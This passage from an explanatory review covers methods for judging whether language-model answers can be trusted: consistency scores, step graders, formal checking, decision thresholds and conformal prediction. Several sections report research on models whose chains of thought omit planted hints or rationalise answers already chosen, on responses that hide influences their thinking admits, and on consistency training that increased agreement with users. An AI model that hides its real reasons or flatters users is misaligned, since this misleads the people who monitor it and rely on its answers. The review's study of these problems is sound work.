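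Training might change the underlying estimates rather than just average them. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta, Naphade and Zou) describes a method that penalises a model during training whenever its confidences allow a Dutch book. According to the workshop abstract, this made models more coherent than training on the Brier score did, including on kinds of questions outside the training set. The abstract gives no figures and doesn't claim any gain in accuracy.

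Asking for a chain of thought is a much easier intervention. When Matta and colleagues added a prompt to think step by step, Llama-3-8B's average product-rule gap fell from 0.244 to 0.144, and its calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212. Its sensitivity to rewording barely changed. The drop in the product-rule gap is some evidence against the paper's claim that common interventions leave structural violations unchanged, although the test was small.

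Training for consistency can also cause problems that a consistency score won't reveal. Pres and colleagues, who favour such training, cite a 2026 experiment in which it made models more inclined to agree with the user. A model that has learned to give matching answers may match them to something other than the truth, such as the user's opinion. This is another reason to keep true answers in the training objective, as Pres and colleagues recommend.

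### Consistency across neighbouring facts

Consistency could also indicate how well a model's correct answers hold up when the prompt is misleading. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Adding misleading material to the prompt reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until the prompt showed other AI agents agreeing on Jacob Palis.

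To predict which answers would survive, Xu and colleagues tested the model on related facts, such as other details of Viana's career. They compiled an average of 7.84 such neighbours for each of 2,000 facts. If p₀ is the share of samples in which the model gets the original question right, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for its m neighbours, the score is

S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

A model that always gets the original question right, and gets four neighbouring questions right in 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of samples, scores 0.36^(1/4) = 0.77. If the model never gets one of the neighbouring questions right, its score is zero.

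For each of four models, Xu and colleagues took facts that the model had answered correctly in every sample and compared the highest-scoring 35% with the lowest-scoring 35%. When other agents supplied misleading information, accuracy fell by 11.3 to 18.7 points in the high-scoring groups and by 22.6 to 28.8 points in the low-scoring ones. Agreement between samples couldn't have separated these facts, because it was 1 for all of them.

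The score measures consistency less than its name suggests, because it counts how often the neighbouring answers are correct. A tester therefore needs an answer key for all of them, and a model with a coherent but false account of Viana's career would score badly. Xu and colleagues show that a model is more likely to keep giving a correct answer when it also answers related questions correctly. That is useful, but it doesn't help anyone judge an answer they can't check.

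Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use probes on a model's hidden states, so they don't need an answer key at test time. In their example, a model is equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but its belief about Oslo is less secure because it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden.

Dies and colleagues score a model's belief P by testing it against every other statement the model doesn't reject. A probe estimates the probability of P given each statement in turn, and the score is the share of statements for which that probability stays above the model's threshold for belief. They tested 12 models on statements about cities, medical uses of drugs, and word definitions, for 36 combinations of model and subject. They matched beliefs that had similar probabilities when no other statement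 was given, then challenged the model repeatedly in conversation. In 30 of the 36 combinations, beliefs with lower scores changed more.

This is better evidence that relations between answers contain information that a single confidence score lacks. But it concerns how easily a belief changes, not whether it is true. A false belief can also be stable, and consistency then makes a model worse if it keeps that belief when a user tries to correct it.

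### When a model approves its own work

Many automated systems rely on a model to check its own output, such as a coding assistant that reviews its own changes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measures whether ten models apply a concept the same way when writing as when judging. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the rewritten question. In others, it writes an example of a concept, then judges whether the example is valid. A score of 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

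They then compared this score with how many doctor-confirmed medical mistakes each model repeated for each medical concept, which gave 440 observations. After adjusting for accuracy on a standard medical test, they found that more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. The coefficient was 1.116, so a score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

Although there are 440 observations, the evidence for this link is limited because nearly all of it comes from differences between ten models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed for errors shared within a model as well as within a concept, the p-value rose from below 0.000001 to 0.036. The link also became much weaker when they left out one of the 12 tests, in which a model writes a correct answer with an incomplete reason and then judges it.

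One possible explanation is that some models approve almost anything. In many of the tests, a model counts as consistent if it confirms that its own output meets the requirement, so a model that habitually says yes would score well. It might also be bad at noticing missing safety advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this habit from real consistency. The habit is less of a problem in the checks on forecasts, because a model fails if it says yes to both a statement and its negation.

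Mancoridis and Hitzig also repeated the analysis adjusting for each model's overall level of mistakes, so that it compared concepts only within the same model. The coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66), and a model's consistency on a concept didn't predict whether it would make mistakes there. Someone who has already chosen a model therefore can't use this score to decide which of its medical answers to double-check.

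## Checking the steps of a single chain of reasoning

Comparing a model's answers to related questions can show that it made a mistake, but not where. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to examine the chain of thought given with the answer. The reviewer can check whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps, whether any steps contradict each other or the answer, and whether the chain actually produced the answer.

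A chain can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a model writes this about the coat that costs £84 after a 30% discount:

1. The discount was 40%.
2. So £84 is 60% of the original price.
3. 84 ÷ 0.6 = 120.
4. The coat originally cost £120.

The answer is right only because two mistakes cancel out. The discount was 30%, and 84 ÷ 0.6 is 140.

| Check | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Mark the final answer | Nothing |
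| Compare the premises with the question | The wrong discount |
| Check each inference against the lines before it | The wrong division |
| Look for lines that contradict each other | Nothing, unless the checker works out that 40% off £120 leaves £72, not £84 |
| Delete lines 3 and 4 and let the model continue | Probably a new answer, £140 |
| Change line 3 to "84 ÷ 0.6 = 140" and ask for the answer | Whether the model still says £120, which would suggest that the chain didn't produce it |

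Models sometimes make mistakes that cancel out. The marking guide in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* describes a problem that asks for m + n. Since 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 both equal 29, a solution with the wrong pair of numbers still gets the right total.

### Right answers from faulty steps

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 146 competition problems with a final answer. The models got 117 answers right, but mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged only 58 of those 117 solutions (49.6%) to be sound. Thirteen of the 117 were for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and none of those 13 solutions was sound.

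The standard was strict. For example, a solution failed if it relied on a pattern from a few examples without proving that the pattern always holds. Such a solution is a bad proof, but the pattern is still some evidence for the answer, so the result doesn't mean that half of the right answers were lucky.

Omissions seem to be more common than false statements in model-written proofs. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, averaged over the models tested, 85.0% of solutions had a logical gap, 59.7% generalised improperly from simple cases, and only 6.8% contained a miscalculation. Checking the arithmetic would find few of these faults, and so would searching for contradictions, because a missing argument doesn't contradict anything.

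*What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) scored the steps of maths solutions separately for relevance, coherence and correctness. When the final answer was wrong, relevance and coherence stayed higher on average than correctness, so a chain that reads well may still contain false steps. Automatic checks miss many false steps. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, arithmetic checks and a language-model judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts marked in solutions with correct answers.

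A right answer is especially weak evidence of good reasoning when there are few options. On one type of true-or-false question, about 96% of the faulty outputs from Google's Gemma had the right choice but wrong reasoning, according to *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025).

### Separating premises from inferences

A checker has to distinguish premises from inferences, because a premise must match the question, a source or the facts, while an inference must follow from earlier lines.

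Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, had models list the facts behind each answer and give a confidence for each fact. In one example, a model was asked whether Quentin Tarantino or Akira Kurosawa won an Academy Award first. It correctly answered Kurosawa, dating his first award to 1980 and Tarantino's to 1994. Kurosawa's was actually in 1951, but the answer still follows from the model's dates, so only checking the premises can find the mistake. The model's confidence was 0.8 in the answer but 0.3 in the 1980 date.

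Earlier work had found right answers with faulty evidence in 31% of cases on the same set of Japanese questions. Among several models and methods, the best AUROC for identifying such cases from confidence in the separate facts was 0.84.

Inferences raise a different problem, how to mark a step that builds on a mistake. Line 2 of the coat chain follows from line 1, but it is false. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) argues that correctness is ill-defined for single steps after an error. It therefore labels prefixes (the question plus the chain up to some step) and counts every prefix that includes the first error as wrong. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of frontier models' solutions to recent olympiad problems, marks a step as wrong if it derives from an earlier mistake. A grader that compared line 2 only with line 1 would pass it, so the same grader can score differently on two benchmarks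 just because their marking rules differ.

### Step graders

A process reward model is trained to grade chains step by step. Given a prefix of a chain, it returns the probability that the prefix contains an error. Developers use these scores to reward good steps in training, hence the name, but they can also help someone check a finished chain. A general-purpose language model can also grade steps when prompted to.

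The usual test is ProcessBench, which contains solutions to maths problems ranging from school to olympiad level. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the whole solution as correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes how the scoring works. Let a be the share of faulty chains in which the grader picks out exactly the first wrong step, and b the share of correct chains in which it finds no error. The score is their harmonic mean:

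F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A grader that approves every chain locates none of the errors (a = 0) and approves all of the correct chains (b = 1), so it scores 0. A grader that locates 60% of the errors and approves 90% of the correct chains scores 0.72.

Among newer benchmarks, PRMBench requires the grader to find every wrong step, not just the first, according to *GPRM* (2026). *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers science and logic, and records the type of each error and why the step is wrong.

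Current models can be good at checking reasoning steps in artificial problems. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested graders on 100 synthetic chains of 7 to 10 steps. Gemini 3.1 judged 94.1% of the steps correctly and located the first unsupported step in 82.5% of the chains. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 47.9% and 16.0%.

The paper takes the gap between the two scores to confirm that locating the first error is more than ordinary step classification. But the gap would exist anyway, because finding an error at step 4 requires four correct judgements in a row. A grader that was 94.1% accurate on each step, and whose mistakes were independent, would do that 0.941⁴ = 78% of the time. The skill also transferred poorly to real solutions. When the researchers trained a small grader on 20,000 of their synthetic examples, its average F1 on ProcessBench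 rose from 4.1 to only 19.2 out of 100.

Guo and colleagues built a checker that prompts a language model to examine one step at a time, with the rest of the solution as context. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 for detecting flawed solutions from 75.9% to 83.4%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected solutions that were flawed) and recall (the share of flawed solutions that the checker rejected). On the 146 problems with a final answer, 60.3% of the solutions were flawed, so a checker that rejected every solution would have scored 75.2%, almost as high as the starting score. The reported scores may also cover the dataset's proof problems, which could have a different share of flawed solutions.

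### Grading olympiad proofs

Many proofs have no final answer to mark, so a grader has to judge the whole argument. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the grade by a chosen number of marks. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

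The main measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). If O_ij is the number of solutions with grade i from one grader and j from the other, and E_ij is the number that chance would produce, then

QWK = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O_ij / Σ (i − j)² E_ij

QWK is 1 when the graders always agree and about 0 when their grades are unrelated. It squares the difference between grades, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

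The two experts' grades had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. The experts gave identical grades to 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%. None of the 20 language models agreed with the experts' grades as closely as the experts agreed with each other. The errors in these solutions were planted, however, and a model's own errors might be easier or harder to detect.

Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each possible grade, then judge those arguments repeatedly, with more attempts on the promising or uncertain grades. They report that this raised quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement between sets of grades, by 26.4% over the best earlier method.

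Users who only need a pass-or-fail mark may not need an expensive grader. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open-weight models agreed with the reference marks as well as frontier models did, at 1% to 10% of the cost. Accepting a proof only when every judge passed it reduced the share of bad proofs among those accepted (higher precision), while a majority vote rejected fewer good proofs (higher recall). Requiring unanimity makes sense when someone will rely on the proof without reading it.

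### Translating the chain into logic

A language model that grades reasoning steps can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model that wrote the steps. A logic solver avoids this problem because it determines mechanically whether one formula follows from others. But a language model usually has to translate the chain into formulas first.

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, check a chain as follows:

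1. A language model translates the next step into a logical formula.
2. A solver tests whether the formulas accepted so far imply the new one, contradict it, or do neither.
3. If they do neither, the language model looks for a missing premise in the question, in a source document or in common sense, and the solver tests the step again.
4. The chain passes only if every step follows from premises that are consistent with each other.

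In their example, a document grants benefits to anyone under 21 who lives with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. One step in the chain is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023, which doesn't follow from his birth year alone. The language model therefore adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, and the step passes the check.

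Feng and colleagues write that if the chain had contained "at most 15", the solver would have reported a contradiction. Their formulas don't support this, because "at most 15" is compatible with "at most 18". The solver would find only that the claim doesn't follow. Common sense rules out 15 for someone born in 2005, but the added premise sets only an upper limit.

They tested the method on chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column, derived from their figures, shows how often the chains that failed had right answers.

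| Questions | Chains that passed | Right answers among these | Right answers among chains that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Passing was strong evidence that an answer was right on the logic puzzles, but it made little difference on the biomedical questions, where three-quarters of the chains failed. Most failures occurred because the method couldn't find adequate support for a step. The step may have been wrong, or the search for premises may just have fallen short. The table counts right answers, so it doesn't show how many of the chains that passed had sound steps.

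When Feng and colleagues showed the model what had failed and let it revise its chains, the pass rate on ProofWriter rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two datasets, pass rates rose by 8 and 10 points, while accuracy rose by only 0.6 and 1.4 points. The revisions made the chains easier to verify without making the answers much more accurate.

### When the translation is wrong

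For mathematics, the usual tool is a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its premises. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original sentence.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often Lean can process a translation that is not faithful to the original statement. They had eight systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean, and accepted a translation if Lean could process it and two language models from different families judged it faithful. Their own system produced translations that Lean could process for 87.2% of the statements, but accepted translations for only 57.7%. People then reviewed the translations that Lean could process but the models had rejected, which covered 29.5%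 of the statements, and confirmed errors in those covering 23.8%. More than a quarter of the translations that Lean could process were therefore wrong.

A small change in translation can make a theorem trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example that every continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum, which means that some point is at least as high as every other. One plausible translation reverses the order of the quantifiers, so that for every point there is some point at least as high. This is always true, because each point is as high as itself. Lean would accept a proof of this statement, but that proof would not establish the original theorem.

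Translators may also repair the mistakes that the checker is supposed to find. In the coat chain, a translator might turn "84 ÷ 0.6 = 120" into "84 ÷ 0.7 = 120", which Lean can prove. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction in *FaithformBench*. They took valid steps from ProcessBench, altered them to make them invalid, and had eight systems translate both versions. If a prover could prove the translation of an invalid step, the translator must have changed the step's meaning.

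All four systems fine-tuned for translation often corrected errors silently, and the ones that handled valid steps best did so most often. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did so significantly less often. In one case, a fine-tuned system called Kimina declared x to be a whole number in a problem where 3ˣ = 5. No whole number satisfies that equation, and any statement can be proved from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable.

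The test relies on the alterations making the steps invalid, which Cornish and colleagues assume most of them do. It can also miss errors, because the prover sometimes fails to find a proof that exists and a translation can change a step's meaning without changing whether it is true.

A formal proof may leave the original argument unchecked, even if the proof is valid and its statement is faithful to the original. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), which translates proofs from Euclid's *Elements*, points out that a formal proof should also reflect how the written argument reaches its conclusion. If a prover proves the theorem in a different way, the theorem is true, but the model's chain of reasoning could still contain many mistakes. The paper therefore splits the written proof into segments and formalises each one.

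A solver cannot establish that the premises are true. If a checker accepts "the discount was 40%" as a premise, line 2 of the coat chain follows from it. Feng and colleagues use a language model to judge whether each premise is acceptable, and it approved between 84% and 93% of the common-sense premises on the three sets of questions. Those approvals are as fallible as any other model output. Formal checking is still useful because a person then has to verify only the premises and the translation, not every step.

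### Regenerating from a prefix

In another method, the tester cuts the chain partway through, has the model write a new ending, and checks whether it reaches the same answer, without judging the steps themselves. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models on four sets of maths and science problems, cutting each chain after 75% of its tokens and generating one new ending. Depending on the model and problem set, the new ending repeated the original answer 45.0% to 95.5% of the time when that answer was right, and 14.0% to 61.7% of the time when it was wrong. The models repeated right answers more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations.

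Let r_C be the rate at which right answers come back and r_W the rate for wrong ones. With one new ending, the signal has only two values, so

AUROC = 0.5 + (r_C − r_W) / 2

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had rates of 66.0% and 22.3% on olympiad-level science problems, which gives an AUROC of 0.719. On the same problems, a version of DeepConf reached 0.565 and P(True) 0.568. Across all 20 combinations, prefix consistency had an AUROC between 0.537 and 0.801 and was the best signal in 15. These AUROCs compare different answers to the same problem, so they aren't comparable with AUROCs that pool answers to easy and hard problems.

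If half of GPT-OSS-120B's answers to such a problem are right, an answer that stays the same has a 66.0 / (66.0 + 22.3) = 75% chance of being right, compared with 30% for one that changes.

The signal can also rescue a right answer that would lose an ordinary vote among samples. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and a share π of the samples are right. When a new ending changes the answer, Iwase and colleagues give both answers the same partial vote, so these votes cancel. Only answers that come back affect the result. With enough samples, the right answer wins if π × r_C > (1 − π) × r_W, or

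π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

With rates of 66.0% and 22.3%, the right answer wins the weighted vote if it appears in just over 25% of the samples, whereas an ordinary vote requires more than 50%. The proof covers only questions with two possible answers. In the experiments, the weighted vote usually matched an ordinary vote's best accuracy with fewer tokens (a median of 4.6 times fewer).

Prefix consistency measures how stable the conclusion is without checking whether the steps support it, so it misses errors that the model makes early and carries into later steps. On the AIME maths competition, GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers recurred 61.7% of the time. The result also depends on where the tester cuts the chain. If the tester cuts the coat chain after line 2, the model will probably divide correctly and answer £140, so the right answer looks unstable. If the cut comes after line 3, the model has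 already written 120 and will almost certainly repeat it.

### Whether the chain produced the answer

Checking the steps of a chain cannot rule out that the model settled on an answer first and then wrote the chain to justify it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this post-hoc reasoning.

Researchers often alter the chain to test whether the answer depends on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut chains short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased the text. If the model gives the same answer, the answer probably didn't depend on the part that changed. Changing line 3 of the coat chain to 140 is a test of this kind. However, a model will also keep its answer if it notices the planted mistake and corrects it, which is what a user would want.

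Other experiments alter the question. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added hints that pushed models towards particular answers, and found that the models' chains didn't mention the hints. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar finding for reasoning models. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that models can also write plausible chains for answers that contradict each other.

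*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a test of twelve reasoning models in which the models' thinking acknowledged a planted influence 87.5% of the time, while their responses to the user did so 28.6% of the time. Someone who reads only the response could therefore miss an influence that the thinking mentions.

### Choosing first and finding the numbers later

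In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied questions that a model should answer by comparing two numbers, such as which of two rivers is longer. They also asked each model for the numbers separately, to see whether its choices matched its own figures. Without a chain of thought, the choices often didn't match the figures and depended partly on which name came first in the question. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model preferred.

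Letting the Qwen3 models think first raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points and increased the rate at which their choices matched their own numbers by about the same amount. That rate should have been close to 100% if the models had simply retrieved both numbers and compared them, but it was lower.

Lehmann and colleagues then read a sample of the chains. In many, the model appeared to choose an answer before it retrieved any numbers, and then produced numbers that supported its choice. In others, the numbers differed from those the model gave when asked for them directly, or the model answered without reasoning first.

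This is suggestive evidence, but the study doesn't count how often each pattern occurred. The order of the text also doesn't prove what caused the answer. A model could write a guess first, then check it against the numbers and change it if it was wrong. Whenever the guess was right, the chain would look the same. Swapping the two names would be a stronger test, because a choice based on the numbers should stay the same.

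### Similar reasoning behind opposite answers

If a chain explains an answer, a different answer should come with different reasoning. Jeripity Venkata tested this by giving eight models factual questions along with a false claim from a document. In one version, the user told the model about the source and asked it to think step by step. In another, the instructions were to rely on its own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model accepted the false claim in one version and rejected it in the other.

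Jeripity Venkata used a program to score how similar in meaning the two chains in each case were. The average score was 0.784 for pairs with opposite answers, 0.817 for pairs with the same answer, and 0.140 for chains about unrelated questions. One pair came from asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 about Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer whom the document called a politician. Both chains described the same comet discovery and his work as a guitar teacher, but one then accepted the claim and the other rejected it.

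The study's conclusion that people monitoring a model shouldn't rely on its stated argument goes further than the evidence. Two texts about the same astronomer will get a high similarity score even if one contains a crucial "not". Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before making the comparison, and these may be where a model explains why it trusted one source over the other. The two versions also gave different instructions about the document, so the same facts could reasonably lead to different answers.

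The results also varied between models. GPT-4o's reasoning did change reliably when its answer changed, but this finding is based on 12 cases. The study is a single-author preprint with placeholder names in its reference list, so its figures need independent confirmation.

Among 2,263 responses that accepted the document's claim, Jeripity Venkata confirmed only one in which the chain had concluded that the document was wrong. Checking whether each answer matched the end of its chain would therefore have found almost no contradictions, whatever had led the models to their answers.

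### When a valid argument is enough

Even if these experiments show that a chain is unfaithful, it can still be a valid argument. People often guess a result before they can prove it, and this doesn't invalidate the proof. If £84 is 70% of the original price, then the coat cost £120, whatever caused the model to write that. A valid argument is enough when the conclusion follows with certainty and the reader can check every premise and step. Mathematical proofs meet this condition, and so do some legal arguments from a complete set of documents.

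Most arguments make their conclusion more plausible without proving it, so it matters how the model arrived at them. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a job applicant because of two gaps in their employment. The gaps may be real, but the model could have left out the applicant's strengths or ignored similar gaps in other applications. If it would have given equally plausible reasons for hiring the same person, its reasons are weak evidence for its recommendation.

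Faithfulness also matters for predicting what the model will do next. A chain might correctly state the lengths of two rivers and choose the longer one, when the model actually chose that river because the question named it first. The argument is valid and the answer is right, but the chain is a poor guide to what the model will answer when the names are reversed.

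## Deciding whether to rely on an answer

Someone who has scored a model's confidence, compared its samples and read its reasoning still has to decide whether to use the answer. That decision depends on how likely the answer is to be correct and how serious a mistake would be.

### The threshold

Let p be the probability that an answer is correct. Let B be the gain from relying on a correct answer and L the loss from relying on a wrong one, both compared with not using the answer. The expected gain from relying on it is

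pB − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p(B + L) is greater than L, so relying on the answer pays when

p > L / (B + L)

If a wrong answer would do as much harm as a correct one would do good, the threshold for relying on an answer is a 0.5 probability that it is correct. If the harm would be nine times the benefit, the threshold is 0.9, and at 99 times it is 0.99. The same probability can therefore be high enough for choosing a film but too low for choosing a drug dose.

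Often the user can also check the answer. Suppose a check costs K and always shows whether the answer is right. Checking is better than relying on the answer unchecked when (1 − p)L is greater than K, and better than discarding it when pB is greater than K. If B is £10, L is £90 and a check costs £5, the user should discard the answer when p is below 0.5, check it when p is between 0.5 and about 0.94, and rely on it unchecked only when p is higher.

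In these formulas, p is the frequency of correct answers, and a raw agreement of 0.9 or a stated confidence of 90% does not measure it. For example, 48% of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers to hard science questions were wrong. Suppose answers with a raw score of 0.9 are right 70% of the time on similar questions, and L is nine times B. A user who took the 0.9 literally would expect to break even but would lose 2B per answer on average (0.7B − 0.3 × 9B). The user should therefore recalibrate the score on similar questions with known answers before comparing it with the threshold.

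### How many answers to check

If a is the true accuracy and d the margin of error, the number of labelled answers needed for a 95% confidence interval is about

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / d²

For an accuracy near 90% and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139 answers. Halving the margin requires four times as many. All of these answers need scores close to the one the user wants to interpret. If only one answer in five has a score near 0.9, the tester needs about 700 labelled questions to get 139 answers with scores in that range.

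Even then, an audit that finds 90% accuracy can't establish that the model meets a 90% threshold, because its true accuracy could be 85% or 95%. The measured accuracy has to be clearly above the threshold.

An audit that finds no errors can also be misleading. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers is (1 − e)ⁿ. A run of 60 correct answers is compatible with an error rate of about 5%, which would produce such a run 4.6% of the time. A run of 20 is compatible with an error rate of nearly 14%. To support a threshold of 0.99, a tester would need 299 correct answers in a row.

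These calculations assume that the tester picks the questions at random from those the model will be asked, and decides how many to label before seeing the results.

### Answering only some of the questions

In selective answering, a system uses answers whose confidence is above a cutoff and passes the rest to a person. The tester wants a cutoff that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a target, but the cutoff that looks best on a small labelled set may look good partly by chance.

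One remedy is to list the cutoffs in advance, start with the strictest, and move down only while the upper confidence limit on the error rate stays below the target. Suppose the target is 10%. At a cutoff of 0.99, the system accepts 60 labelled answers and none are wrong, so the upper limit is about 5%. At 0.95, it accepts 120 and 5 are wrong, so the upper limit is just under 9%. At 0.9, it accepts 200 and 16 are wrong. The observed error rate of 8% is below the target, but the upper limit is about 12%, so the tester stops and uses 0.95. With 95% limits, this procedure has at most a 5% chance of picking a cutoff whose true error rate exceeds the target.

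Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of accepting or rejecting one. It works like this:

1. For each of n questions with known answers, the tester records 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct answer.
2. The tester sorts these scores from low to high and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new question, the set includes every answer for which 1 minus the confidence is at most q.

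The set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α if the new question comes from the same source as the others. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted order, so it is no higher than q at least 1 − α of the time. The confidences don't have to be calibrated, although poor ones produce large sets.

With 99 labelled questions and α = 0.1, q is the 90th-lowest score. If q is 0.75, the set includes every answer with a confidence of at least 0.25. When ten samples on the coat question split 7, 2 and 1, the set contains only £120. If they split 5, 4 and 1, it contains both £120 and £109.20, and someone has to choose between them.

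The guarantee is an average over all questions, so it doesn't justify relying on an answer just because it is the only one in its set. Suppose half of 1,000 questions get large sets that always include the correct answer, and the other half get a single answer that is right 80% of the time. The sets contain the correct answer for 900 of the 1,000 questions, which meets a 90% guarantee, even though one in five of the single answers is wrong.

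Conformal prediction doesn't solve self-consistent errors either. If none of the model's samples contains the correct answer, that answer has a confidence of zero and a score of 1. Once ten of the 99 labelled questions are like this, q is 1 and the set has to include every possible answer.

### When the questions change

Both methods need the new questions to resemble the labelled ones. Suppose a model's high-confidence answers are right 95% of the time in arithmetic and 60% in law. If nine-tenths of the audited questions are arithmetic and the rest are law, accuracy in the audit is 91.5%, just above a threshold of 90%. If users then ask equal numbers of arithmetic and law questions, accuracy drops to 77.5% with no change in the model or its confidence scores, and relying on an answer loses 1.25B on average.

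Real signals can fail in this way. *Trust in One Round* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that signals based on token probabilities collapsed on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Step checks can also become a poorer guide to whether an answer is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models on artificial school maths problems where a program can verify every chain of reasoning exactly. On problems like those in training, right answers and valid chains nearly always went together. On the hardest problems, which needed longer reasoning than any in training, 31.6% of the right answers had invalid chains.

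A user can watch for such changes by labelling a random sample of the accepted answers each week. Labelling only the rejected answers would miss the errors that matter, which are in the answers people rely on.

### Combining confidence with step checks

The threshold formula takes one probability, so someone with several signals has to combine them. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this for a single chain in *ChainUQ*. They train a probe on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, with the final answer's tokens marked, to produce an initial confidence estimate. A larger model, Mistral-Small-24B, then reads the question, any documents and the chain, and judges whether each step is supported, is consistent with earlier steps and helps to justify the answer.

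Yu and colleagues turn these signals into two estimates. The anchor, s_an, is a recalibrated version of the probe's confidence. The other, s_re, also uses the step judgements, token probabilities and several other features. The final confidence mixes them:

confidence = α × s_re + (1 − α) × s_an

The method fits a separate α for each range of s_re, so the step evidence counts for more in ranges where it has proved reliable. It then recalibrates the final result.

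In one example, the question is whom the students chosen for a fellowship should be able to "lead" or guide. The model answers "leadership", which doesn't identify whom they should lead. The probe gives this answer a confidence of 0.649, but the judge rejects the last two steps, and the final confidence is 0.096. The correction can also raise confidence. In another example, the model correctly compares the sizes of two bands, and confidence rises from 0.089 to 0.998 after the judge accepts all four steps.

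The table compares a standard recalibration of the probe's confidence with the full method. HotpotQA and MuSiQue require facts from several documents, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need common sense, and bAbI uses short artificial stories.

| Questions | ECE, probe only | ECE, with step evidence | Brier, probe only | Brier, with step evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.157 | 0.049 |
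| MuSiQue | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.224 | 0.159 |
| StrategyQA | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.111 | 0.109 |
| bAbI | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.197 | 0.148 |

Yu and colleagues' headline result is a reduction in ECE of up to 45%, from 0.020 to 0.011 on HotpotQA. The improvement in the Brier score on that dataset matters much more. They also report an average relative gain in AUROC of 3.1%, which matches a comparison with one rival probe, UHead. The gain over the best rival on each dataset averages about 1.8%. These AUROCs are probably for the probe alone, because an AUROC of 0.759 on HotpotQA is consistent with a Brier score of 0.157 but not with one of 0.049.

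So most of the benefit seems to come from the judge, a model three times the size of the one that wrote the chain. Some of it may also come from the way the answers were marked. On three of the datasets, the same judge also marked the final answers, so its mistakes in judging steps and marking answers could coincide. On StrategyQA, where a program compared the answers with the key, the step evidence improved the Brier score by at most 0.01 for each of the four models tested, compared with at least 0.03 on the other datasets. The improvement could also be smaller there because only 160 StrategyQA questions were available for fitting the correction. Two larger judges agreed with at least 91% of the original judge's step judgements, but they could share some of its mistakes.

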